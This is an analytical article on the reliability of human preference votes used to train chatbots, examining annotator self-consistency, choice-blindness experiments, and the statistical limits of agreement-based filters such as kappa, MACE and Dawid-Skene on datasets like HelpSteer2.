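*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a direct test of self-agreement on chatbot responses. Participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves, so they did not have to guess what someone else wanted. One answer used stored information about the participant and the other did not. A language model had selected pairs in which this made a substantial difference. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

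| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Rate | *p* implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

The formula assumes only two possible answers, but these participants could also say that the responses were about the same. In all 75 comparisons, they preferred one response on the first viewing, so a later tie counted as a change. Ties made up 18% of the study's main data. If they were as common on the second viewing, more than half of the 24 changes were to a tie, and only ten or eleven were from one response to the other. The participants may have been more consistent than a *p* of 0.8 implies.

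The sample is also small. The 95% interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 78% even if all 75 comparisons were independent, and they are not fully independent because some people made several. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable than slight ones, but a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in six if strength made no difference. The conditions favored consistency because people judged answers to their own questions and the answers differed noticeably. Paid annotators who compare two similar answers to a stranger's question may well switch more often.

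The researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences, and they note that its accuracy of 72.8% approaches the repetition rate of 73.9%. But accuracy can exceed the repetition rate. A model that always chose the response a voter leans toward would predict a single vote correctly with probability *p*, or about 85% of the time here. Maximum accuracy would be as low as 74% only if every preference were either completely firm or a coin toss.

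Comparing how often people disagree with themselves and with each other requires measuring both in the same group. Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 crowdworkers to label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks were to identify offensive language, positive or negative sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an expression refers to something. The workers disagreed with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time and with each other 33.3% of the time, so most of the disagreement between them would have appeared even if they had all shared the same leanings.

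The workers were assigning labels rather than casting preference votes, and the researchers had chosen texts that divided earlier annotators, so they would probably repeat more of their labels on ordinary texts. Still, a few erratic workers can't explain the average, since the least consistent worker repeated 67.5% of labels and the most consistent 81.5%.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two rates to diagnose why people disagree. If annotators disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item is probably subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators did poor work. To test this, two researchers labeled each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their final labels did not explain the workers' consistency. The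 idea is still reasonable, but the experiment does not support using it to classify individual items.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found much steadier annotators. Eight people rated how similar pairs of chatbot responses were, from 1 to 5, overall, in meaning and in form. Each person rated three pairs again, with the responses in reverse order, after at least 12 other items. For each kind of similarity, they gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of the 24 repeats and never changed it by more than one point. Ratings from different annotators were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons. The annotators seem to have had different but steady standards. However, the short gap may have helped them remember their first ratings, and judging similarity is a different task from choosing a preferred response.

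### What an unstable answer can mean

A person may change their answer because they have a non-attitude, or no real opinion. Besides unstable answers, Converse's evidence for this idea in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* included a comparison of candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the public. He measured how well a person's view on one issue predicted their view on another. The average correlation between domestic issues was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public.

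The biographical article *Philip Converse* explains that people's answers on some issues looked almost random over two and four years. If the weak links between opinions simply meant that ordinary people combine their views in unusual ways, each person's answers should have been stable over time. A researcher could check preference votes in a similar way, by testing whether someone who prefers the short necklace answer also prefers short answers to other questions.

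Another explanation is that people construct their preferences on the spot, as the psychologist Paul Slovic described in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher value when they put a number on each. If people treat chatbot responses the same way, an attentive person may give one response the higher score from 1 to 100 and vote for the other, even on the same afternoon.

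A constructed preference can also be quite stable. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, but nearly all students offered more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the general level of the prices was arbitrary but the prices made sense relative to each other. Similarly, a voter who rewards a bulleted list in her first comparison might keep rewarding lists. She would then be consistent on a retest, even if a different first pair would have given her a different habit.

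An annotator whose answers change can still have a preference. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply to Converse, reexamined interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960. It argues that a person can hold an attitude and still give somewhat different answers over time, and it rejects the claim that only 20% to 30% of the public had true attitudes while everyone else declined to answer or responded at random.

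Random utility theory, which economists use to model choices, makes this idea precise. Each time a person compares two responses, the value she places on each has a fixed part, *u*, and a random part, and she picks the response with the higher total. Under a common assumption about the random part, her probability of choosing A follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with *u* in place of each competitor's score. If she picks A 80% of the time, her *u* for A is about 1.39 higher than her *u* for B. She will sometimes choose B, but she has a real preference for A that enough votes will reveal.

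Ghafouri and colleagues accept this account for many constructed preferences. They agree that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training a model on it can be defensible. They object that random utility theory does not distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, or from someone whose choices follow irrelevant features such as wording or response order.

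The concern about irrelevant features seems more serious. Someone with no preference who picks at random will choose each response about half the time, and the formula correctly gives neither response a lead. For a ranking, it doesn't matter whether she had no opinion or found them equally good. But someone who always clicks on the left will repeat every choice if the order stays the same and reverse them all if it changes. In a retest that keeps the original order, this habit would look like a firm preference.

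### Sorting inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. These scores aren't preference votes, but both datasets contain similar items that the same person scored separately.

To find these items, the researchers used a model that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar numbers. They kept pairs of prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for it were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent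 on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These figures are a poor guide to how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 pairs in PRISM had the same response as well as the same prompt, and a person can reasonably give different scores to different responses. The PRISM rate is also uncertain, because an appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, with 55% labelled inconsistent. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs in PluriHarms, the annotator gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful.

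Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts are a better test because the prompts in each pair make essentially the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Wording evidently affects some judgments a great deal, but three pairs are too few to show how common this is, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

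PRISM also includes exact repeats, in which one person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The most striking case is a user's "Hello", to which the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" One annotator scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which scores for an exact repeat differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them into four types:

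| Type | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference to report | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a flaw in the task distorts the score | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
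| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may not be fully formed | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The table does not show how common each type is among all ratings, because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistent scores and don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. So one genuine preference out of 44 is not evidence that genuine preferences are rare.

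The researchers also sorted the cases themselves, largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They therefore classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes. The scores differed little between the two main types, with an average difference of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. The boundary between the types is also uncertain. The researchers wrote in their coding guide that someone might prefer more or less detail in an answer about geocaching, yet they labeled the geocache case a non-attitude. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

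Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing high-inconsistency annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this result, they measured inconsistency by comparing how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much random selections of that person's scores varied. They did not use repeated items. By this measure, someone who gives 20 to a mild prompt about animal cruelty and 90 to a graphic one looks less consistent than someone who gives both 90, even though the first person may be making a finer distinction.

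The researchers got this result from a simulation in which they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and compared the majority labels from the full group with those from the half that varied least. In an appendix, they report 17 changed labels but not the total needed to check the 18.6%. The less variable half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The choice of annotators clearly affects the labels, but some of the change may come from keeping stricter annotators rather than those with more stable preferences.

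### When people defend a choice they did not make

Another experiment tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. In earlier studies of "choice blindness", researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly switched the photographs, and found that most people did not notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this method to preference votes. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, they saw a new page with one response, labeled as their choice, and were asked why they had chosen it. Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected.

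Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

But failing to report a swap does not prove that a person had no preference. The page showed only one response, without labeling it A or B, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen. Someone can prefer one text for good reasons and then mix the two up. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since online workers are paid to finish the task and have little reason to object. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that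 the response was not the one they had chosen.

The reasons participants gave also suggest that many of their original choices still influenced them after the swap. In 69 of the 200 swaps (34.5%), the reason matched the response the participant had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. In 42 cases (21%), it matched the swapped response, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. Wu used language models to sort the reasons, with manual checks. Participants never repeated a comparison, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same choice again. Wu lists this as a question for future research.

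The 42 reasons that matched the swapped response show that people can argue specifically for a response they had just rejected. This matters for datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference, which require annotators to justify each choice. A detailed justification is good evidence that the annotator read the response, but much weaker evidence that they would choose it again.

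## Why can an agreement filter not tell a careless vote from a subjective one?

The usual way to find careless preference votes is to compare voters with each other. An agreement filter drops or down-weights items, votes or annotators with low agreement, on the reasoning that people who read the responses will mostly reach the same verdict, while people who click at random will not. On open-ended prompts, attentive people may disagree almost as often as random clickers, so low agreement is weak evidence of carelessness. If some voters consistently have minority tastes, the filter can even remove them before it removes anyone careless.

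### Dropping items and dropping people

The simplest filter drops contested pairs. Nvidia applied a mild version to HelpSteer3-Preference, removing pairs with widely scattered ratings. A strict version keeps only the pairs on which everyone agrees. The remaining data show perfect agreement, but some of it is luck, since four people who vote by tossing coins will be unanimous on one pair in eight.

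Strict filtering also changes whose preferences end up in the data. Suppose 80% of people always prefer the more detailed answer, 20% always prefer the shorter one, and four people chosen at random vote on each pair. They will be unanimous on about 41% of pairs, and the detailed answer will win 99.6% of those. A filter that keeps only unanimous pairs would therefore remove almost all evidence of the preference for shorter answers.

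Other filters drop annotators. One calculates Cohen's kappa between each pair of annotators, averages the results for each person, and removes those with the lowest averages. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, compared this filter with several others, including CrowdTruth, which multiplies an annotator's agreement with other people by their agreement with the combined label. CrowdTruth gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items, which helps someone who dissents on a few ambiguous items among many clear ones. But if nearly all the prompts are equally open-ended, discounting them all by the same amount barely changes the annotators' ranking.

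An analyst can filter annotators only if the dataset records who cast each vote. This information had been discarded in two of the four datasets examined in *Whose Gold?* (2026), a paper on how the choice of annotators affects reference labels.

An agreement filter also has no obvious stopping point. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that dropping the annotator who agrees least with the others always raises overall agreement, however good that person's work was. An analyst could therefore keep dropping annotators until only one remained.

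### Inferring who is reliable

More elaborate methods estimate the correct labels and the annotators' reliability together. Most descend from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which aimed to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answer. It studied five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

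The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, lists the unknowns in their model: one true category for each item, the frequency of each category, and the probability that a given annotator will give each response to an item of each category. The analyst knows only the responses, so the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Treat a provisional set of labels, usually the majority votes, as correct, and estimate how often each annotator gets each category right.
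2. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each label, with more weight on the annotators who seem accurate.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and both labels are equally common. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, the odds in favor of A are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4 to 1. The algorithm gives A an 80% chance of being correct, even though B has more votes.

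MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a simpler relative. Hovy and colleagues designed it for paid online work, where some people answer quickly and carelessly to earn more. Their model describes how a set of labels might come about:

1. Each item has one true label, and every label is equally likely.
2. For each item, chance decides whether an annotator is "spamming". Each annotator has a competence, θ, which is the probability of *not* spamming.
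3. An annotator who is not spamming gives the true label.
4. An annotator who is spamming picks a label without regard to the item, from a personal set of probabilities. One spammer may always choose the first option, while another may choose evenly among them.

The software then searches for the competences and spamming habits that make the recorded labels most probable. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators make mistakes even when they try, but they left such mistakes out to keep the model simple.

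Under this simplification, two annotators who disagree on a preference vote cannot both be paying attention. A sincere voter might choose the more popular response 80% of the time. If MACE treats that response as the true label, someone who spams evenly would match it half the time, so the voter's estimated competence, θ, solves θ + (1 − θ)/2 = 0.8, which gives 0.6. MACE would estimate that this voter spammed 40% of the time. For a sincere voter who chooses the popular response 60% of the time, the estimate would be 80%.

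MACE normally gives such people less weight and keeps their labels, but some researchers use its scores to remove annotators. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected five human annotations per item for a dataset about common-sense judgments of duration. For each batch, the researchers discarded all the work of the annotator with the lowest MACE competence, recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6.

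This may be reasonable for questions about duration, if most people share the same expectations. But the procedure can also remove people who vote carefully. If 80 of 100 attentive people always prefer detail and the other 20 always prefer brevity, alpha starts at about 0.36 and passes 0.6 once the procedure has removed ten of those 20.

Dawid and Skene's model and MACE both assume that each item has one true label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) identifies this as a key assumption of earlier models and proposes a model with a separate truth for each group. Its simulations split 150 annotators 80–20 into two groups and varied the share of items on which the groups held different opinions. As that share rose, both older models continued to recover the majority's labels but increasingly missed the minority's. With only two labels, a single answer that matches the majority's opinion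 on an item that divides the groups must be wrong for the minority.

One way to defend the assumption is to define the truth as whatever most people would choose. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) suggest this in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, where their running example is the subjective question of whether an image is suitable for children. The definition makes sense for someone who wants to know which response is more popular. But an annotator's "error rate" then measures only how often that person is in the minority, which is not evidence of carelessness.

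### How large is the gap?

Suppose every honest voter chooses the more popular response with the same probability, *p*, independently of everyone else. Two honest voters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the same formula as for a repeated vote, with a second person in place of a second viewing. Someone who clicks at random agrees with anyone half the time, whatever the other person prefers. The gap between the two rates is

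p² + (1 − p)² − 1/2 = 2(p − 1/2)²

Because of the square, the gap shrinks quickly as opinion becomes more evenly divided.

To tell an honest annotator from a random clicker, an analyst needs enough comparisons between the annotator's votes and other people's votes on the same items. For a test with 5% significance and 80% power, the usual formula puts that number at roughly 1.96 divided by the square of the gap between the two's expected agreement rates. Such a test wrongly flags about one honest annotator in 20 and catches four random clickers in five.

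| *p* | Two honest voters agree | A random clicker agrees | Gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 50% | 0.32 | about 20 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 50% | 0.08 | about 300 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 50% | 0.02 | about 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Few annotators vote often enough for the lower rows. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average annotator cast roughly 20 to 30 votes, and each pair had two to four other voters. This gives between 40 and 125 comparisons per annotator, which is plenty if *p* is 0.9 but too few if it is 0.7. MultiPref's 189 annotators cast about 210 votes each, and each vote can be compared with three others, which gives about 630 comparisons. These counts overstate the evidence, because comparisons of one vote with several others on the same pair are not independent.

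Measured agreement roughly indicates which row applies. If the two labels are equally common, the four students' average kappa of 0.06 corresponds to a gap of about 0.03, and a filter would need some 2,200 comparisons per annotator. MultiPref's kappa of 0.268 corresponds to a gap of about 0.13, for which a filter would need only 110. A filter might therefore detect a person who clicked at random throughout MultiPref, provided the honest annotators all lean the same way.

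Collecting more votes on each pair also helps. Honest voters pick the more popular response with probability *p*, and random clickers pick it half the time. If an analyst knew which response was more popular, the gap between the two groups would be p − 1/2 instead of twice its square. At *p* = 0.6, about 200 pairs would then be enough. But the analyst has to infer the more popular response from the votes, and even 25 honest votes per pair would identify it only about 85% of the time.

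Karger and colleagues prove that the number of votes needed per item for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the crowd's quality. They measure quality by the average of (2p − 1)², where *p* is each worker's probability of answering correctly. If all workers have the same *p*, this average is exactly twice the agreement gap. Workers with a *p* of 0.6 must therefore cast 16 times as many votes as workers with a *p* of 0.9.

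### When the same people are always in the minority

So far, we have assumed that all honest voters lean the same way, so at worst an analyst can't tell them from random clickers. The filter does more damage if people have stable tastes and the same people are always outnumbered.

The table uses the earlier example, in which 80% of annotators always prefer detail and 20% always prefer brevity. It shows how often each kind of annotator agrees with a randomly chosen attentive annotator. The kappas hold if the site shuffles the responses' positions and records votes as left or right.

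| Annotator | Agreement with a random attentive annotator | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers detail | 80% | 0.60 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0 |
| Prefers brevity | 20% | −0.60 |

A filter that removes annotators with the lowest agreement first will remove everyone who prefers brevity before it removes any random clickers. Any cutoff strict enough to catch the clickers therefore also excludes that whole minority. The remaining annotators agree perfectly, so the filter will appear to have worked.

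MACE can't separate the two groups either. A random clicker matches the majority's choice half the time, which implies a competence of 0. Someone who prefers brevity never matches it, but competence cannot fall below 0, so that person also scores 0.

Dawid and Skene's method can reverse the labels of annotators who are reliably wrong, as Raykar and Yu (2012) explain in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*. This is sensible if someone maliciously gives the opposite of every correct answer, because that person's labels are as informative as those of someone who is always right. In the 80–20 example, however, the algorithm would wrongly count each sincere vote for the short answer as evidence that the detailed one was better.

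The example is extreme, and less persistent disagreement does less harm. If the two groups disagree on only 30% of pairs and everyone agrees on the rest, the minority agrees with a random attentive annotator 76% of the time, well above the clickers' 50%. The minority falls below the clickers only when the groups disagree on more than 62.5% of pairs. The filter also works better if every pair splits people 80–20 but over a different quality, such as length on one pair and tone on the next. Everyone is in the majority most of the time, and honest annotators agree with each other 68% of the time.

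The risk is therefore greatest when most votes depend on one lasting taste. A preference about length is a plausible example, since verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in the samples that Zhang and colleagues read. But those samples don't show whether the same people always preferred the shorter response.

Medical statisticians had recognized this problem by 1988, when Walter and Irwig warned in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that the observers who agree least with the majority may be just as accurate as the others but use different criteria. They analyzed chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, which three experienced readers had checked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Using a Dawid-Skene-type model, they estimated that the second reader missed 36% of true cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the other two, and raised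 about three times as many false alarms. They concluded that this reader was either less accurate or used a different diagnostic strategy. They could not tell which from the readings alone, even though each worker either had the condition or did not.

### When honest votes look random

If *p* is exactly 1/2, more data will not help. An honest voter may read both responses carefully and still be equally likely to choose either, independently of other voters and of her own earlier choices. Any record of her votes is then just as likely to come from a random clicker, so a rule that uses only the votes must remove such honest voters as often as careless ones.

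Average kappa, MACE, the Dawid-Skene model and any future agreement filter cannot tell a careless vote from a subjective one, because the votes themselves do not contain that information. Raykar and Yu define a spammer as an annotator whose labels are statistically independent of the true labels, but an attentive person who compares two equally good responses also meets that definition.

The argument depends on the votes being independent. Suppose half of all honest people prefer detail on every pair and half prefer brevity. Each of them agrees with a randomly chosen honest voter 50% of the time, so a filter based on average agreement can't separate them from clickers. But any two honest people agree either always or never, while a clicker agrees with everyone about half the time, so a method that groups like-minded voters could find the clickers. A careless person who always clicks the response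 on the left also leaves an obvious pattern if the site records the positions of the responses.

Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude from their study of the four students that careless votes are often indistinguishable from arbitrary ones, and that filtering by agreement may not be viable for open-ended prompts. Their argument requires only that honest opinion be close to evenly split on many prompts, so it does not depend on the exact agreement rate in that small study. They add that dishonest voters can go unnoticed on ambiguous prompts, where either choice looks plausible.

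### One vote per prompt

Analysts usually can't measure agreement on a public platform because a pair of responses usually gets only one vote. Chiang and colleagues counted 243,329 votes from 90,051 Chatbot Arena users by January 2024, an average of 2.7 per user, but they could compare voters on the same responses only where experts had rejudged a pair.

The models that infer reliability also need several votes on the same item. Walter and Irwig count the unknowns for a question with two possible answers. The unknowns are each observer's two error rates and how often the true answer is positive. With one observer, there are three unknowns but only one independent number in the data, the share of positive answers. With two observers, there are five unknowns and three numbers. With three, there are seven of each, so the analyst needs at least three votes per item unless they make further assumptions.

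Platforms can instead compare people's votes on the same models, even if the prompts differ. Chiang and colleagues designed a test that compares each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same two models, and flags the user if the votes, taken together, are too unusual. Zhao and colleagues also suggest checking whether each user's overall ranking of the models resembles other people's, since voters may disagree about individual responses but agree about which models are better.

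Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, build this idea into the ranking formula. They add a number for each annotator, θ, to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(s_A − s_B)))

Unlike MACE's competence, this θ measures how closely an annotator's votes follow the model ranking. An annotator with a high θ nearly always votes for the higher-ranked model. At zero, the votes are unrelated to the ranking, and below zero the annotator tends to prefer the lower-ranked model. Liu and colleagues propose warning or excluding annotators whose θ is too low.

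Comparing models instead of responses solves the overlap problem, but differences in taste can still lower a sincere voter's θ. A voter who likes short answers may keep choosing a concise model that ranks low and end up with a negative θ. A voter who mostly asks for movie recommendations may see little difference between strong and weak models and get a θ near zero, as a random clicker would.

Few voters cast enough votes for anyone to estimate θ. Liu and colleagues used 33,000 Arena conversations from 13,000 internet addresses, but kept only annotators with at least 50 votes. That left 42 people and 4,321 votes, about 13% of the total. In a simulation, they altered some of these annotators' votes and identified the altered annotators with about 90% accuracy. However, even their "random" alteration changed every win into a tie or a win for the other model. Someone clicking at random would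 often vote for the original winner by chance, and so would be harder to distinguish from an honest voter with weak preferences.

### Where agreement filters work

The same arithmetic supports using agreement filters when items have clear answers. If attentive people choose the correct response 90% of the time, about 20 comparisons are enough to identify someone who clicks at random. Honest annotators also have no lasting differences of taste on these items, so the filter doesn't penalize them for their taste.

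Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on tasks of this kind, for which they had expert answers. Online workers had judged which meaning a word had in context, whether one sentence followed from another, and how events were related in time. The competence estimates from MACE's best version had correlations of 0.90 to 0.91 with the workers' actual accuracy. Average kappa had lower correlations, at 0.70 for the sentence task, 0.80 for the event task and only 0.13 for the word-meaning task. In the word-meaning task, nearly everyone had correctly chosen the same few labels, which makes kappa misleadingly low.

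An agreement filter works only when there is a correct answer that most attentive annotators can find. If three annotators overlook an error such as the misplaced Sieve of Eratosthenes and a fourth notices it, the fourth will look like the least reliable.

Many datasets mix clear and open-ended prompts. Suppose 20% of pairs have an obvious winner and honest annotators split evenly on the rest. Across all pairs, honest annotators agree 60% of the time, and an analyst needs about 200 comparisons to identify a random clicker. On the clear pairs alone, honest annotators always agree, and about eight comparisons are enough. An analyst who can identify the clear pairs should therefore measure agreement only on those. If an annotator does well on them, the analyst can keep all of that annotator's other votes, including votes nobody else agrees with.

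## What do agreement filters remove in practice?

To find out whom an agreement filter removes, researchers need a dataset whose careless annotators have been identified by other means. Such datasets are rare, because teams often lose or delete careless work. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their comparison of filters and could use only two. They rejected HelpSteer2 and MultiPref because neither records which annotators were careless. The best evidence on filters therefore comes from tasks other than preference votes.

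### A test with known spammers

In the first dataset, DICES-350, people rated how safe chatbot conversations were. In the second, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, answered a survey about their experience of working there.

| | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Items each person answered | 350 | 16 |
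| Answer scale | 3 points | 7 points |

Both datasets' creators identified the spammers from several kinds of evidence, including attention checks, metadata and the labels themselves. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some of these classifications may be wrong. The filters may also look slightly better than they are, because they use the same labels that helped identify the spammers.

The researchers scored every annotator by average kappa, MACE competence and CrowdTruth quality. They then removed the lowest-scoring people, a few more each time, and compared the results with random removal.

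When CrowdTruth measures an annotator's agreement with other people, it gives more weight to agreement with high-scoring annotators. Each score therefore depends on the others, so the software recalculates them all until they settle. This can quickly lower a minority's scores. If 80 people always prefer detail and 20 always prefer brevity, the 20 start with an average agreement of 0.20 with other people, which falls to about 0.02 after one round of reweighting.

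A filter that removes nobody classifies 84.6% of annotators correctly in DICES-350 and 80.7% in the survey, because most people are honest. Removing a spammer raises this accuracy and removing anyone else lowers it, so a filter beats the baseline only when more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat the baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. They did best at 2% to 4%, which is about three to five people. Even if all five were spammers, 14 of the 19 spammers would remain. CrowdTruth and random removal soon fell below the baseline. On the survey, no filter beat the baseline at any cutoff, so at least half of the people removed at each cutoff were honest.

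This is a demanding standard. If 40% of the people a filter removed from the survey were spammers, the filter would find spammers at twice the rate of random removal and still do worse than removing nobody. Fleisig and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which CrowdTruth identified spammers with 88% accuracy, but removing nobody would score almost as well on DICES-350.

Fleisig and colleagues found that all three filters also generally reduced the entropy of each item's remaining labels, CrowdTruth most of all, while random removal did not. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and rises as answers spread out. They also compared each item's average rating after filtering with its average among all the honest annotators. On the survey, the difference changed little until a filter had removed 5% of people, and then grew. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than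 with the other methods. Some growth is unavoidable because a smaller group's average tends to differ more by chance.

Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of annotators, which limits the damage from filtering but leaves most of the spammers in the data. At most six people would be removed from DICES-350 and ten from the survey, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES-350 and 30 of the 40 in the survey would stay.

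### Spammers who never vary

Most of the known spammers resembled other annotators in both their scores and how varied their answers were. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. The detectable spammers in these data were therefore less random than honest annotators, whereas an agreement filter works best against people who answer at random.

To test this explanation, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with two artificial kinds. When the artificial spammers answered at random, all three filters did clearly better than removing nobody. Kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets when the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, which the researchers attribute to the high agreement this strategy produces. MACE identified all of these spammers on DICES-350 because it can learn that a particular spammer always gives one answer. It failed on the survey,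 where most questions had the same most common answer, so a person who always gave it looked perfectly competent.

Neither dataset contains choices between two responses, which matters for the result on fixed answers. If a site shuffles the positions of the responses, always clicking on the left doesn't raise a voter's agreement. The closer parallel to a fixed answer is always picking the longer response without reading either. Where most people prefer longer responses, a voter who does this will agree with them more often than a careful reader who prefers shorter ones.

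Direct evidence on whether attentive annotators agree more often in preference votes is mixed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read two responses before choosing between them. Annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the paper interprets as indecision. A filter that drops disagreeing votes would therefore drop many from people who were comparing the responses closely. But annotators who re-read text agreed more often, so some forms of careful reading are associated with higher agreement.

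### Filtering in preference datasets

The makers of preference datasets often filter far more than 5%. Nvidia's team excluded about half of all the annotations it collected for HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2* describes several steps:

1. Three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it.
2. The team kept the three annotations that agreed most.
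3. The company that supplied the annotators reviewed the work, and removed annotations from people it considered untrusted or who consistently disagreed with others.
4. The team dropped every pair on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples.

Step 2 would raise agreement even if everyone voted at random. When five people choose between two responses, at least three must choose the same one, so keeping the three most similar votes would always produce perfect agreement. A five-point scale weakens this effect but does not remove it.

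The table shows the weighted kappa of the first annotations for each attribute, and how much it rose as the process went on.

| Attribute | Kappa of first annotations | Rise after steps 1–3 and clearer guidelines | Further rise after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 |
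| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 |

In the last step, agreement rose by 0.085 on helpfulness, which the filter used, and by nearly as much on correctness, which is closely tied to helpfulness. It barely changed on complexity and verbosity. This suggests that many of the pairs the team dropped divided people over helpfulness in particular. If careless ratings had caused the disagreement on those pairs, the ratings should have been careless on every attribute, and agreement should have risen on all five.

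*HelpSteer2* acknowledges that disagreement can reflect subjectivity or individual preference, and gives this as one reason for not setting the threshold below two points. But the public release left out the contested samples, so nobody outside the project could examine them until Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations.

Part of the rise in agreement before step 4 probably came from clearer guidelines, for example on whether a coherence rating should take earlier turns of a conversation into account. The team clarified the guidelines and filtered annotations over the same period, so we can't tell from the kappas how much each contributed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, therefore goes too far in arguing that high agreement scores *require* eliminating annotators or labels that diverge.

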